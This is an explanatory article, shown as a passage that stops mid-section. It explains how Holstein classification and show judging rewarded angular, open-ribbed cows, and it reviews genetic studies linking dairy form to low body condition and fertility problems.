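# How dairy cattle scoring rewarded angular, thin Holsteins, and what it cost the cows

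## What a dairy classifier scores and how geneticists compare traits

The Holstein is the black-and-white breed that dominates American dairying. For most of the twentieth century, people who judged Holsteins by eye, on farms and in show rings, gave points to cows that looked sharp, open-ribbed and lean, because such cows tended to give more milk. Geneticists later found that this look is associated with low body fat, delayed pregnancy and more disease. Their evidence comes from scores of cows' bodies and from the statistics breeders use to tell inherited differences from differences in feed and care.

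### Four ways of rating a cow

A classifier is a trained person whom a breed association sends to farms to score cows' bodies. Breeders of American Holsteins pay Holstein Association USA for these visits. According to the association's *Classification*, its staff classifiers visit each region of the country every seven months and score 17 individual traits. Owners choose among several programs. The most comprehensive covers every cow that has calved normally in the last three years, and the most flexible, Breeder's Choice, lets the owner pick the cows, for instance before a sale or a show.

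The association uses a score in its genetic evaluations only if the program obliged the owner to present that cow. Otherwise, breeders would present their good cows, and those cows' fathers would look better than they are. The association's older *Herd Classification Policy* also forbids owners to move cows into or out of a herd to include them in its classification or keep them out.

Much of a classifier's work is scoring linear traits. A linear trait is a single body feature scored from one biological extreme to the other, on a scale of 1 to 50 in the United States. Stature, for example, runs from extremely short to extremely tall. Ted Halbach, who coaches dairy judging teams at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lists several conditions that a linear trait must meet, including that the scorer records "degree rather than desirability". A stature score of 45 means only that the cow is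 very tall.

The final score measures how close a cow comes to the breed's ideal. The classifier marks her out of 100 in each of five divisions and adds up the marks with fixed weights. Holstein Association USA's *Linear Descriptive Traits* gives the weights for cows as 40% for the udder, 20% each for dairy strength and for feet and legs, 15% for front end and capacity, and 5% for the rump. A hypothetical cow with 86 for udder, 88 for dairy strength, 82 for feet and legs, 84 for front end and capacity, and 80 for rump would get a final score of 85, the bottom of the "Very Good" bracket. "Excellent" starts at 90. Ten more points for dairy strength would raise her final score to 87. The classifier also allows for a cow's age and how long she has been milking since her last calf.

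A high linear score can lower a cow's final score. A two-year-old loses points if she is taller than 59 inches or shorter than 53, under a change that the trade magazine The Bullvine reported in *Holstein Association Adjusts Classification Scorecard*.

Show judges instead rank the cows in the ring against one another. They compare each cow with an ideal that the show scorecard divides into frame, dairy strength, rear feet and legs, and udder (Mississippi State University Extension, 2024). At the 2025 International Holstein Show, the judge placed a five-year-old over a four-year-old largely on her udder, and the four-year-old over an older cow because the younger cow's front teats sat "just a little bit nicer" (The Bullvine, *International Holstein Show*, 2025). Such a placing can make a cow's family famous, but geneticists can't use it because they need numbers that mean the same thing in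 every herd.

A selection index ranks animals by the genes they are likely to pass on. It is a weighted sum of genetic estimates for different traits, and the weights usually reflect each trait's monetary value. For example, an index might add 10 cents for each extra pound of milk and subtract $10 for each extra day a cow takes to become pregnant. A bull whose daughters should give 1,000 pounds more milk but take three days longer to become pregnant would score $100 − $30 = $70. A bull whose daughters should give 900 pounds more with no delay would score $90 and rank above him. If the index left out the delay, the first bull would rank higher.

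### Ribs for dairy form, pelvis for body condition

Dairy form, one of the two scores that matter most here, is the American linear trait for openness of rib and angularity, and it runs from "extremely tight" to "extremely open". Officially, classifiers judge it by the ribs. In *Body Condition Score and Dairy Form as Indicators of Dairy Cattle Disease*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Tennessee, Dechow (2003) defined the trait as the spacing between a cow's ribs, but thought many classifiers probably also consider her general angularity. Fat affects the score either way, because it fills the hollows between the ribs and makes the whole cow look rounder.

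Outside the United States, the matching trait was long called angularity. In June 2023, ICAR, the international body for animal recording, revised its international standard, *Conformation recording Appendix 1* (2021), and renamed the trait "rib structure". Scorers now give 60% of the weight to the arch of the ribs and 40% to their slant, and the standard explicitly excludes openness. Anyone who compares rib scores across countries or decades has to check which definition the scorers used.

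Body condition score (BCS) rates how much fat a cow carries, usually judged around the pelvis. Bastin and Gengler (2013), in *Genetics of body condition score as an indicator of dairy cattle fertility*, reproduce the scoring chart used in the Walloon Region of Belgium. Its scale runs from 1, where every part of the skeleton shows, to 9, where every bony point is rounded. The scorer first looks at the outline of the rump between the hip bone and the pin bone (the bony point beside the tail), which forms a V in thinner cows and a U in fatter ones. A V means a score of 5 or less. The scorer then feels for a pad of fat on the pin bone, and a cow without one scores 3 or less. American farmers and their consultants have used a scale of 1 to 5. Holstein Association USA's classifiers began scoring body condition in the fall of 1997, on the same 1 to 50 scale as their other traits, and the association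 still lists it as a research trait.

BCS is better validated than dairy form as a measure of fat. Dechow cites a slaughter study of cows of various breeds that found a correlation of 0.87 between BCS and whole-body fat percentage, and an ultrasound study in which the depth of fat under the skin of the pelvis accounted for 36 to 65% of the variation in BCS. He knew of no such check for dairy form, but thought it possible that dairy form reflects fat over the ribs and front end that a scorer looking at the pelvis misses. The two scores can also disagree for an individual cow, since some open-ribbed cows are fat and some tight-ribbed cows are thin.

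A dairy cow draws on her body fat after calving because her milk yield climbs faster than her appetite. For about two to four months she spends more energy on milk and upkeep than she eats, a state called negative energy balance. Her BCS usually falls to its lowest point 40 to 100 days after calving, and then she rebuilds her reserves. Bastin and Gengler call this normal, since all mammals turn body stores into milk. Cows differ in how deep the deficit goes and how long it lasts, and researchers link a deep or long one to metabolic disease and a late return of fertility. Fattening a cow before calving doesn't solve the problem, because cows that calve fat tend to lose more. Measuring the deficit directly requires weighing what each cow eats, which commercial farms cannot afford, so most studies track the change in BCS instead.

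### How daughters' scores become a bull's figure

A bull has no udder and gives no milk, so breeders judge him by his daughters. His predicted transmitting ability (PTA) for a trait estimates the genetic merit he passes to his offspring. If one bull has a PTA of +2 points for dairy form and another has 0, the first bull's daughters should average two points more open than the second's, given similar mothers and farms. The PTA for type, or PTAT, is the same kind of estimate for overall conformation.

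An artificial insemination company sends a young bull's semen to many herds and waits for his daughters to calve. It can then ask Holstein Association USA to score them, a service the association sells as Sire Evaluation for Type. Under the older classification policy, unregistered cows also count if the association knows who their father was.

How far to trust a PTA depends on the number of daughters and on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is due to inherited differences. For a bull with n daughters and no other information, Dechow used the formula

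reliability = n / (n + k), with k = (4 − h²) / h²

where h² is the heritability. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. For a trait with a heritability of 0.25, k is 15, so 15 daughters give a reliability of 0.5 and 60 daughters give 0.8. At a heritability of 0.04, which is typical of fertility, k is 99. The same 60 daughters then give only 0.38. A company could thus know early and well how angular a bull's daughters were, while it still knew little about how readily they got pregnant.

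Many herds use semen from bulls with attractive figures. Dechow analyzed 128,478 young cows that had only 1,645 fathers, an average of 78 daughters each after he excluded bulls with fewer than 20. He cites another study in which six bulls had more than 1,500 daughters apiece. The sons of popular bulls become candidates for the next round of selection. A preference on the scorecard can therefore reach herds that no classifier has visited.

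### Separating genes from feed and care

Suppose bull A's daughters average 27 for dairy form and bull B's average 23. The gap may not be genetic, since B's daughters may live on farms that feed more grain. Artificial insemination spreads each bull's daughters over many farms, and most farms use several bulls, so geneticists can compare A's daughters with B's in the same barn, on the same classification visit, after adjusting for age and days since calving. Each bull's daughters mostly have different mothers and live in different herds, so if A's daughters score higher in barn after barn, the most likely reason is the genes they inherited from A. This reasoning fails if farmers breed their best cows to favored bulls or give those bulls' daughters the best stalls.

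The same comparison also gives the heritability. A bull passes on half of his genetic value, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the variance among bulls, measured through their daughters, is a quarter of the genetic variance. In an invented example where scores have a total variance of 64 and the variance among bulls is 4, the genetic variance is 4 × 4 = 16, and the heritability is 16/64 = 0.25.

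Sloppy scoring lowers heritability because it adds to the total variance without changing the genetic part. Most of the heritability estimates for body condition score that Bastin and Gengler collected are between 0.20 and 0.50. They tend to be lower where many scorers worked across many farms, and higher in research herds with one trained scorer.

Geneticists use two kinds of correlation to compare a pair of traits. The phenotypic correlation is between the traits as observed in the animals, with the effects of genes and environment combined. The genetic correlation, r_g, measures how the inherited influences on the two traits vary together, from −1 to 1. In the half-sister design, it depends on whether bulls whose daughters score high on one trait also have daughters who score high on the other. No cow needs a record for both traits, because the fathers connect the two sets of records.

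The genetic and phenotypic correlations between two traits can differ greatly. If the environmental influences on the traits are unrelated, the phenotypic correlation is r_g × h_X × h_Y, where r_g is the genetic correlation and h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the traits' heritabilities. With a genetic correlation of 0.5 and heritabilities of 0.25 and 0.04, the phenotypic correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. A farmer watching his own cows would see no connection between the traits, even though they tend to be inherited together.

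Phenotypic and genetic correlations can even differ in sign. In Dechow's farm records, cows that were fatter at calving lost more condition afterwards, with a phenotypic correlation of about 0.54, but cows with a genetic tendency to be fatter lost less, with genetic correlations between −0.11 and −0.48. Part of the positive correlation arises because he calculated the loss by subtracting a later score from the score at calving. To avoid this effect, he estimated the genetic correlation again with the two traits taken from separate groups of cows, and it was still negative.

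A genetic correlation does not show why two traits are related. The same genes may affect both traits, one trait may cause the other, or both may result from a third, such as milk yield. Geneticists often repeat an estimate after adjusting for yield to check for that last possibility.

### What selection on one trait does to another

Breeders who select on trait X also change any trait Y that is genetically correlated with it, whether they record Y or not. The change in Y per generation is

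correlated response in Y = r_g × i × h_X × σ_AY

Here i is the selection intensity, how far the chosen parents are above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations of X. The term h_X is the square root of X's heritability, and σ_AY is the genetic standard deviation of Y, the typical size of the inherited differences in Y.

To illustrate with round numbers, let X be dairy form, with a heritability of 0.25 and a genetic standard deviation of 4 points. Let Y be days open, the number of days from calving to the next conception, with a genetic standard deviation of 12 days. Suppose the genetic correlation is 0.5 and the selection intensity is 1 for both parents. Selecting for dairy form then raises it by 1 × 0.5 × 4 = 2 points per generation and raises days open by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 12 = 3 days.

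A simpler version leaves out the details of the breeding program. When selection moves X by one genetic standard deviation, Y moves by r_g genetic standard deviations. In the example, raising dairy form by 4 points adds 0.5 × 12 = 6 days open.

The formula does not include the heritability of Y, so a trait that looks almost wholly environmental can still change substantially if its genetic standard deviation is large in absolute terms, as 12 days would be. Suppose days open have a heritability of 0.04. A breeder who selected directly for fewer days open, using each cow's own record and the same intensity, would gain 1 × 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 days per generation, less than the 3 days that selection for dairy form adds. The order reverses when breeders choose bulls on PTAs based on daughter records, because the square root of the reliability then replaces h_X. For a bull with 60 daughters recorded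 for both traits, that is about 0.9 instead of 0.5 for dairy form and about 0.6 instead of 0.2 for days open. At equal intensity, choosing bulls for fewer days open would then reduce days open by more than choosing them for dairy form would increase them, in the ratio of 0.6 to 0.45 (0.9 times the genetic correlation of 0.5).

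## How the scorecard and the show ring came to reward a sharp, lean cow

### Scales of points, dairy temperament and True Type

People were judging dairy cows by points before there were Holsteins in America. In 1834 a committee of five cattle dealers on the island of Jersey drew up the first Scale of Points for the island's cows, according to the American Jersey Cattle Association. *Weighting Components of Type in Classifying Holsteins* (Atkeson, 1967), a master's thesis at Michigan State University, mentions a 20-point scale that John Jacob published in 1830. These early scales covered both production and body features that breeders took for signs of production or soundness. American Guernsey breeders introduced the first such scorecard in the United States in 1887, and the other dairy breeds followed.

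By the early twentieth century, American judges also had a theory of why a good cow looked the way she did. They looked for a strong constitution, a large capacity for feed, good blood circulation and a "nervous" or "dairy" temperament, meaning an inborn tendency to turn feed into milk instead of flesh. On this theory, a cow that stayed plump while milking had the wrong temperament. A good cow was wedge-shaped from three directions. From the side she was deeper at the udder than at the chest, from above wider at the hips than at the shoulders, and from the front she narrowed upward from the chest floor to the withers, the ridge between the shoulder blades. The wedge depends mostly on bone and udder, but fat on the neck and withers makes it less distinct.

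Breeders in the Netherlands, where the Holstein's ancestors came from, preferred a robust animal. Until the 1940s they thought that an extreme dairy build made a cow prone to tuberculosis, according to the historian Bert Theunissen. Dutch scientists complained that breeders who claimed to "see" a cow's qualities were producing smaller, deeper and beefier cattle, while milk yields had hardly risen in 10 to 15 years. Dutch farmers sold both milk and meat from these cows but made most of their profit from milk, which the American preference for sharp cows was at least meant to favor.

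The Holstein-Friesian Association of America, renamed Holstein Association USA in 1994, used its True Type models to show members an ideal cow and bull to breed toward. American breed associations had such models by 1940, when Harrison and colleagues, cited by Atkeson, described the scorecard as a way to compare real cows with the models. Atkeson dates the Holstein association's first herd classification program to 1928. At first a cow received only a letter rating, and numerical scores came later.

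The association updated its pictures of the ideal Holstein in the 1970s and commissioned new paintings for 2012, according to Hoard's Dairyman's *New ideal US registered Holstein cow and bull images commissioned*. *New “Ideal” Holsteins Unveiled*, in the trade magazine Dairy Herd Management, described the new cow and bull as "Leaner, more dairy in appearance."

### The unified scorecard, 1943 to 1994

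Five breed associations formed the Purebred Dairy Cattle Association (PDCA) in 1940, and one of their main aims was a common scorecard. Cattle of the same breed looked different in different parts of the country, which made them hard to compare in a show ring. The first unified card came out in 1943. *Dairy Judging*, a Holstein Foundation workbook for young judges, lists revisions in 1957, 1971, 1982 and 1994, and more have followed.

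The card was also used outside the breed associations. A 1965 Wisconsin rule required state graders to evaluate dairy animals by the 1957 edition. The certificates they issued were not allowed to resemble purebred registration papers, so the state evidently expected the grades to be used in selling ordinary cattle too.

Each breed adapted the card, and the Holstein version of January 1967 had four divisions. By 1994 the PDCA card had five. Harbaugh (2007), in *Judging Guide*, a handbook from the magazine Hoard's Dairyman, reprints the 1994 text. The two sets of weights line up roughly as follows:

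| Holstein card, 1967 | Points | PDCA card, 1994 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General appearance | 30 | Frame | 15 |
| | | Feet and legs | 15 |
| Dairy character | 20 | Dairy character | 20 |
| Body capacity | 20 | Body capacity | 10 |
| Mammary system | 30 | Udder | 40 |

The dairy character division rewarded the sharp look. The 1994 card defines dairy character as "physical evidence of milking ability" and lists general openness and angularity first, followed by parts of the body in order of priority. The ribs should be "wide apart", the thighs "lean, in-curving to flat", the withers "sharp with the chine prominent" (the backbone behind the shoulders), the neck "long, lean", and the skin "thin, loose, and pliable". Rib spacing depends largely on the skeleton, but a cow with less fat will score better on thighs, withers and neck. Mississippi State University Extension's *Judging Dairy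 Cattle*, a guide for youth contests that uses the same five divisions, is more explicit. It calls for "no evidence of fat" at the neck and withers, and none on the topline or rump.

The card offered some protection against frailty, because its definition of dairy character included strength and judges were to allow for the stage of lactation. But judges rewarded a wide chest and a deep, roomy barrel under a separate division, body capacity, which was worth as much as dairy character on the 1967 Holstein card and half as much on the 1994 card. The Mississippi guide's list of judging terms also places the criticism "narrow, weak, and frail" under body capacity. None of the guide's criticisms under dairy character, which include "throatier", "thicker thighs" and "carrying excess flesh", describes a cow that is too thin.

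### What the look told a farmer without milk records

Angularity was useful to a breeder who had no better information. The US Department of Agriculture began collecting milk and fat records of individual cows in 1895, and farmers formed the first American cow testing association in Michigan in 1905, according to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *U.S. Genetic Milestones*. The department did not publish its first evaluations of bulls until 1936. Cow testing started in Wisconsin, the country's leading dairy state, in 1906, but in the first decades testers there never recorded more than 78,370 cows in a year, a small fraction of the state's herd. A farmer at an auction usually had to judge by eye, and even a farmer who kept careful records had none for a heifer that had not yet calved.

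Leanness in a milking cow is partly a visible result of high yield. If two cows eat the same amount, the one that puts more of the energy into milk has less left to store as fat. But leanness can also result from poor feed, illness or a recent calving, and a judge who sees the cow once may not be able to tell the cause.

People began checking the look against milk records early on. *Dairy Herds*, a New Zealand newspaper article of 1925, reported that a seven-day milk record was two and a half times as good a guide to a cow's milking ability as any part of her conformation, or any combination of parts. The article still argued that farmers should consider conformation when building a herd, because they so often had to choose cows without milk records.

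Atkeson reviews several later studies that compared production records with classifiers' ratings. Copeland (1938, 1941) found a small positive correlation between overall type and production, but yields varied more among cows with the same rating than between one rating and the next. Curtis and Rennie (1961) studied 3,270 cows with at least one milk record. Those rated Excellent averaged 9,334 pounds of milk, and the averages fell with each grade to 7,594 pounds for those rated Fair.

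These figures are weaker support for type than they appear, because the groups were not comparable. About 87% of the Excellent cows had production records, compared with only 45% of the Fair ones, partly because farmers often got rid of low-rated cows before they finished a lactation. Curtis and Rennie also assumed that good dairymen feed and look after their handsome cows somewhat better than the rest, which would make good type seem more valuable than it was.

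For breeding, overall type was a poor substitute for a milk record. Harvey and Lush estimated in 1952 that breeders who selected on type alone would need about 6 to 10 generations to improve production as much as selecting on production would in one. Butcher and colleagues calculated in 1962 that selecting on final type rating, or on any one component of it, would raise milk fat production about a fiftieth as fast as selecting on a single production record.

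Atkeson's own study compared the score for dairy character, the sharp look, with the other parts of the type score. He had the scores that nine official classifiers gave 12,890 Holsteins in 96 Michigan herds between 1963 and 1966. For 1,456 cows at their first classification, he also had a milk record that began within the previous year. Dairy character had a correlation of 0.36 with milk yield, compared with 0.09 for body capacity, 0.06 for general appearance and 0.03 for the mammary system. All the components together had a correlation of 0.37, so the other scores added almost nothing to dairy character as a predictor of yield.

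When scores in the other divisions were equal, cows one grade higher in dairy character (Very Good instead of Good Plus, for example) gave about 2,000 pounds more milk, in a group that averaged 14,955 pounds. But the classifier saw each cow during or soon after the lactation that Atkeson compared with her score. A cow that was milking heavily was likely to be lean that day, so the study shows that classifiers could recognize a cow that was already milking heavily, which is easier than predicting which cows will. His regression also didn't account for differences between herds, and herds with high yields may have had sharper cows for other reasons.

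The classifiers gave this informative division less weight than the card did. Atkeson worked out the weights they were using from how their division scores combined into the final score. Among 2,210 cows under three years old, dairy character had a weight of 0.13 instead of the card's 0.20, and general appearance had 0.37 instead of 0.30. Sharp cows in 1960s Michigan still gained points for sharpness, but fewer than they would have under the card's weights.

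Linear scoring later gave geneticists a cleaner measure. *Body Condition Scores and Dairy Form Evaluations as Indicators of Days Open* (Dechow, Rogers and colleagues, 2004) estimated a phenotypic correlation of 0.42 and a genetic correlation of 0.49 between dairy form score and milk yield in 159,700 American Holsteins. Short and Lawlor had found a genetic correlation of 0.54 in 1992.

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one trait that goes with variation in the other. Here 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.176, so dairy form accounts for about 18% of the observed variation in yield. If both traits follow a bell curve and a farmer picks two comparable cows at random, the sharper one will give more milk about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated.

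The genetic correlation gives the value of dairy form to a breeder who wants more milk. In the formula for correlated response, the gain from selecting cows on dairy form, as a share of the gain from selecting them on one milk record each, is

r_g × h_X / h_Y

where X is dairy form and Y is milk yield. Dechow and colleagues estimated a heritability of 0.25 for both traits, so the two h terms cancel and the share is 0.49. The older dairy character score was less heritable. *An analysis of sire-son and dam-daughter relationships for type traits* (1972), a thesis at Virginia Tech, put it at 0.15 using 30,715 pairs of Holstein daughters and dams. If its genetic correlation with milk was also 0.49, selection on dairy character would have achieved about 38% of what selection on a milk record did.

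Both shares are far above Harvey and Lush's one-sixth to one-tenth, and even further above Butcher's one-fiftieth. This must be partly because Harvey and Lush estimated the effect of selecting on overall type, which combines the sharp look with features that have little to do with yield. Butcher's figure also covers single components, so it is harder to reconcile with the later estimates. Bayley and colleagues, whom Atkeson also cites, reported in 1961 that the genetic correlation between dairy character and production was rather high in Holsteins. They suggested using dairy character to supplement milk records, not to replace them.

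By then the original reason for rewarding sharpness was getting weaker. A breeder who has a cow's milk record doesn't need to estimate her yield from the sharpness of her withers. Appearance could still help breeders judge animals without records, and it could add a little information when a record was short or unreliable. Yet in 1994, nearly sixty years after the first national bull evaluations, dairy character was worth as many points as in 1967.

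### Placing a class and preparing a cow

Young people learn the ideal in judging contests, which use classes of four animals. The Mississippi guide tells beginners to stand at least 25 feet away, compare the four with a mental picture of the ideal cow, place the closest match first and the poorest last, and then order the middle two. Contestants have ten minutes. In some classes they must then defend their placing aloud for up to two minutes, and the defense counts as much as the placing.

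A judge must describe one cow as having more of something than another, and must never simply call her "better". The suggested terms for dairy character include "milkier appearance", "sharper at the point of withers", "cleaner down that topline" and "flatter (leaner or thinner) in the thighs". This format makes it easy to treat leanness as something a cow can always have more of, because a judge can place cow 2 above cow 3 for being leaner in the thighs without saying how lean is too lean.

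Harbaugh calls dairy character the most important clue to a cow's milk production after the udder. She writes that a cow with true dairy quality who has put on weight late in lactation will "milk this weight off in the early part of her next lactation", and that with practice a judge can see past the extra flesh. This is sensible advice for comparing cows at different stages of lactation, but it also makes losing body fat after calving a mark of quality, and Harbaugh doesn't mention how much loss is healthy.

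Exhibitors have several ways to make a cow look sharper than she does in the barn. Hair thickens the outline of the neck and blurs the edge of the withers, so they clip it short before a show. Over a longer period, they can limit the energy in her ration so that little flesh builds up on her neck and thighs, then give her plenty of hay before the class so that her barrel looks deep. In the ring, handlers may "pull throat" on a heifer, drawing back the loose skin under her jaw. Harbaugh mentions this trick to show readers what a clean throat and neck should look like.

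The rules allow clipping and feeding as ordinary preparation. Tampering with an animal to hide a fault or misrepresent her soundness leads to disqualification, and Holstein Association USA's show policy includes standards for ultrasound testing, according to the association's magazine, *The Pulse* (2022). The 2009 scorecard's list of defects, reprinted in the Holstein Foundation workbook, includes "overconditioned," which can bring slight to serious discrimination. The list has no entry for an underconditioned cow, although the scorecard does ask for condition appropriate to the stage of lactation.

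Show results are therefore a poorer guide to ordinary cows than classification scores are. McGilliard and Lush pointed out in 1956 that show cattle are a highly selected group, and that condition and fitting (grooming and preparation) get more attention in the ring than in classification. Most cows that a classifier scores on the farm have not been clipped for a show. It is unclear how often clipping or feeding changes a placing, because the evidence is mostly the experience of people who prepare show cattle.

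Not all the winners were fragile. According to The Bullvine, Snowboots Wis Milky Way won the class for dry aged cows at the National Dairy Cattle Congress in Waterloo, Iowa, when she was nearly twelve years old and heavily pregnant with her eleventh calf. She had plainly coped well with milking and breeding. But she was a survivor, and cows that had left their herds at four could not appear in a class for old cows.

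### What a win was worth

Breeders of registered cattle sell breeding stock as well as milk, so they can profit from a cow's good looks even when they add nothing to her yield. Atkeson, following Rennie, lists the sale value of type separately from its relation to production. A show win or a high classification score makes a cow better known and can raise the price of her daughters and sons. Buyers have some reason to pay more, since each of her offspring inherits half her genes. They may also hope to sell to others who admire the same family.

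For such a breeder, it could make sense to give up some milk for type. Bayley and colleagues calculated that if Holstein breeders treated one grade of type as worth 2,500 pounds of milk, their progress in milk yield would be 28% slower than if they ignored type. Lush had warned in 1945 that attention to "fancy points" weakens selection for useful traits, because a breeder can reject only so many animals. His warning mattered most for a commercial dairyman, who gave up the same progress but had few breeding animals to sell.

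Artificial insemination can make a cow's show wins matter a great deal if they help persuade a company to buy her son. A single bull can have as many as 50,000 daughters, according to Holstein Association USA's *Holstein Breed Characteristics*, and the technique now accounts for 85% of Holstein births.

The evidence for how much this happened is thin. The Mississippi guide calls the dollar value of type "difficult to determine", and adds only that the animals in high demand usually combine good type with excellent production. The trade press has plenty of stories. The Bullvine, for example, describes how the frame and presence of a young Wisconsin bull, Johanna Rag Apple Pabst, impressed Joe Piek in the early 1920s, long before the bull became one of the most influential in the breed. Such stories show that looks could lead to a breeding career. But writers choose animals that became famous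 and leave out the handsome bulls that sired nothing of note.

To measure the effect of winning, an economist would need the sale prices of a cow's relatives before and after her win, along with prices for similar families whose cows placed lower. Semen sales records would show whether farmers used her sons more than bulls with equal figures for milk. Without such a comparison, no one can say how much of the breed's sharpness came from the show ring and how much would have come anyway from selection for milk. Selection for milk alone is a strong influence, because the genetic correlation between milk yield and sharpness is about 0.5.

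## American classifiers score thinness and dairy form side by side, 1997 to 2000

Holstein Association USA's classifiers began scoring body condition in 1997. Geneticists could then compare ratings of a cow's fat and her sharpness made by the same person on the same visit. Dechow and three co-authors did so in *Heritabilities and Correlations Among Body Condition Score, Dairy Form and Selected Linear Type Traits* (2003), which is also the third chapter of Dechow's dissertation. They started with 728,597 records of 613,338 cows, which 29 classifiers had scored by June 2000.

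### Leaving out eleven classifiers

Body condition was a new trait for the classifiers, and some of them gave the same score to far too many cows. To set a limit on how often a classifier could repeat a score, Dechow used a spreadsheet program to draw 10,000 random numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 6, close to the spread of the real scores. The most frequent number made up 6.7% of the draws, but that limit would have been too strict, because a classifier who uses only a few scores can still tell thin cows from fat ones, as some European classifiers do on a scale of 1 to 9. He therefore sorted the random numbers into ten bands of five scores each. The fullest band held 30.1% of the numbers, and he dropped the ten classifiers who had given any single score to more than 30.1% of their first-lactation cows. This limit was lenient enough that a classifier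 who gave a score of 25 to every fourth cow would have passed.

A classifier could also spread the scores normally but judge condition differently from everyone else. To find such classifiers, Dechow used a method from Veerkamp and colleagues (2002) to estimate the genetic correlation between each classifier's scores and those of all the others. The correlation is close to 1 if the bulls whose daughters look fat to one classifier also have daughters that look fat to the rest.

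Of the 19 classifiers still in the data, 18 had scored at least 1,000 first-lactation cows. Seventeen of these had correlations above 0.90 with their colleagues, and Dechow dropped the other, whose correlation was 0.75. He kept the nineteenth classifier, whose 137 first-lactation records were too few to estimate a correlation. In all, he dropped 11 of the 29 classifiers.

High agreement means that the classifiers were scoring the same thing, but that thing wasn't necessarily fat, since they could all have made the same mistake. Dechow tested agreement only for body condition, so the result doesn't show how well the classifiers agreed on dairy form.

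Dropping 11 of the 29 classifiers could have distorted the results if, for instance, those 11 had scored genetically unusual cows. To check, Dechow treated all 29 classifiers' scores from visits on odd-numbered dates and the remaining 18 classifiers' scores from even-numbered dates as separate traits. The genetic correlation between the full and the reduced data was 0.995 for body condition and dairy form, and 1.00 for stature, strength and final score.

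The correlations stayed this high because a bull's figure is based on many daughters. A classifier who gives too many cows a 25 hides real differences among them, but this affects every bull's daughters, so the bulls stay in almost the same order. Excluding the eleven classifiers had a larger effect on heritability, which rose from 0.14 to 0.19 for body condition, but only from 0.23 to 0.25 for dairy form. The average recorded loss of condition between calving and day 69 also rose, from 2.7 to 3.4 points on the 50-point scale, presumably because the remaining classifiers were better at noticing it.

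This check compares each trait only with itself. Dechow did not report the correlation between body condition and dairy form with all 29 classifiers included, though it probably was not very different.

### Dairy form, fat and the final score

The scores of the 128,478 first-lactation cows in Dechow's final data gave these genetic correlations:

| Trait | With body condition score | With dairy form |
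|---|---|---|
| Dairy form | −0.73 | |
| Strength | 0.72 | −0.16 |
| Body depth | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Stature | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Udder composite | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Final score | 0.05 | 0.34 |

Bulls that sired open-ribbed daughters also tended to sire thin daughters and daughters with high final scores. Yet final score had almost no genetic relation to body fat. This seems odd at first, because if open-ribbed cows were thin and also scored well, thin cows should have scored well too.

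They didn't, because classifiers also gave high final scores to big, strong cows, and strong cows tend to be fat. (Strength is a linear trait similar to chest width.) In a larger set of 207,149 cows that included later lactations, final score had a genetic correlation of 0.56 with stature, 0.42 with strength and 0.34 with dairy form. A rough calculation from Dechow's correlations shows how nearly strength and dairy form cancel out. If they are the only two predictors of final score, their standardized weights are 0.46 and 0.39. Body condition, which in this set had genetic correlations of 0.69 with strength and −0.72 with dairy form, should then have a correlation with final score of

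0.46 × 0.69 + 0.39 × (−0.72) = 0.32 − 0.28 = 0.04

Dechow's estimate was 0.08.

So the final score did not reward thinness as such, and its calculation didn't include body condition. But the same correlations imply that, among bulls whose daughters are equally strong, those with thinner daughters tend to have daughters with higher final scores. The partial correlation between body condition and final score is about −0.3. This figure is hard to interpret because fat makes a cow look stronger, so classifiers' strength scores probably partly reflect fat.

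The effect on a herd's fat cover therefore depended on which score the breeder selected for. The genetic standard deviation was about 3.2 points for dairy form and 2.7 points for body condition. By the rule for correlated responses, raising dairy form by one genetic standard deviation would have lowered body condition by 0.72 × 2.7 = 1.9 points, more than half of what an average first-lactation cow lost between calving and day 69. Raising final score by one genetic standard deviation would have increased dairy form by 1.1 points and, if anything, body condition by 0.2 points.

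These figures cover classification on farms at the end of the 1990s, so they aren't evidence of what show judges rewarded or of how classifiers weighed sharpness against strength a generation earlier.

### Open ribs or lack of flesh

A breeder who likes angular cows can argue that dairy form describes a cow's bones, and that a cow can have widely spaced ribs and still carry plenty of fat.

Dechow's results partly support this. The square of the genetic correlation, −0.73, is 0.53, so only about half of the inherited variation in dairy form was associated with inherited variation in body condition. If a breeder compared two bulls by their true genetic merit, the one with more open-ribbed daughters would have the thinner daughters about three times in four. The phenotypic correlation was weaker, at −0.44, so the more open-ribbed of two cows on a farm would be the thinner one less than two times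 in three.

Dairy form was also steadier than body condition. Its repeatability, the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between cows, was 0.61, compared with 0.33 for body condition. One would expect this if dairy form depends largely on the skeleton, since cows gain and lose fat. Body condition was also more closely related to strength than dairy form was. Fat cows looked strong, but sharp cows were only slightly weaker than others.

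People who scored or described the trait did not consider only the ribs, which weakens the defense. Dechow suspected this of many American classifiers. He also cites a description from Interbull, the service that compares bulls across countries, in which a highly angular cow is open-ribbed, flat-boned and free of excess flesh. A 2020 explanation of the American scorecard from the University of Wisconsin–Madison still counts the thighs as well as the ribs under dairy form.

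Italy went further and used angularity in place of a fat score. *National and international genetic evaluations for body condition score and related traits*, Battagin's 2013 doctoral thesis at the University of Padua, describes Interbull's first evaluation of bulls for body condition, in 2009. Italian classifiers had been scoring body condition for only two years, and Italy had no national bull figures for it, so it submitted its angularity figures as the best available predictor.

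Estimates from other countries are close to the American one. Dechow reports that Veerkamp and Brotherstone (1997) found genetic correlations between −0.47 and −0.77 for body condition and angularity in a British research herd. In *Genetic parameters for body condition score, locomotion, angularity, and production traits*, Battagin, Sartori and colleagues (2013) estimated a genetic correlation of −0.61 for Italian Holsteins, though the phenotypic correlation was only −0.24.

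The United States and Britain can reasonably be compared because their classifiers scored nearly the same trait. Interbull estimated the genetic correlation between American dairy form and British angularity at 0.89.

Dechow also cites a Dutch study in which first-lactation cows with more North American Holstein ancestry were thinner. The average body condition score fell from 5.4 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale as the share of North American Holstein genes rose from 50% to 100%. This is equally consistent with decades of American preference for sharp cows and decades of selection for milk, which also makes cows thinner.

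### Both scores through the lactation

A cow's fat can shrink during the ten weeks after calving and then return, but the spacing of her ribs can't change that way. If dairy form scores rise and fall during a lactation, fat must be affecting them. The same four authors followed both traits in *Heritability and correlations for body condition score and dairy form* (2004), using 135,178 records of 119,215 cows from the same classification program.

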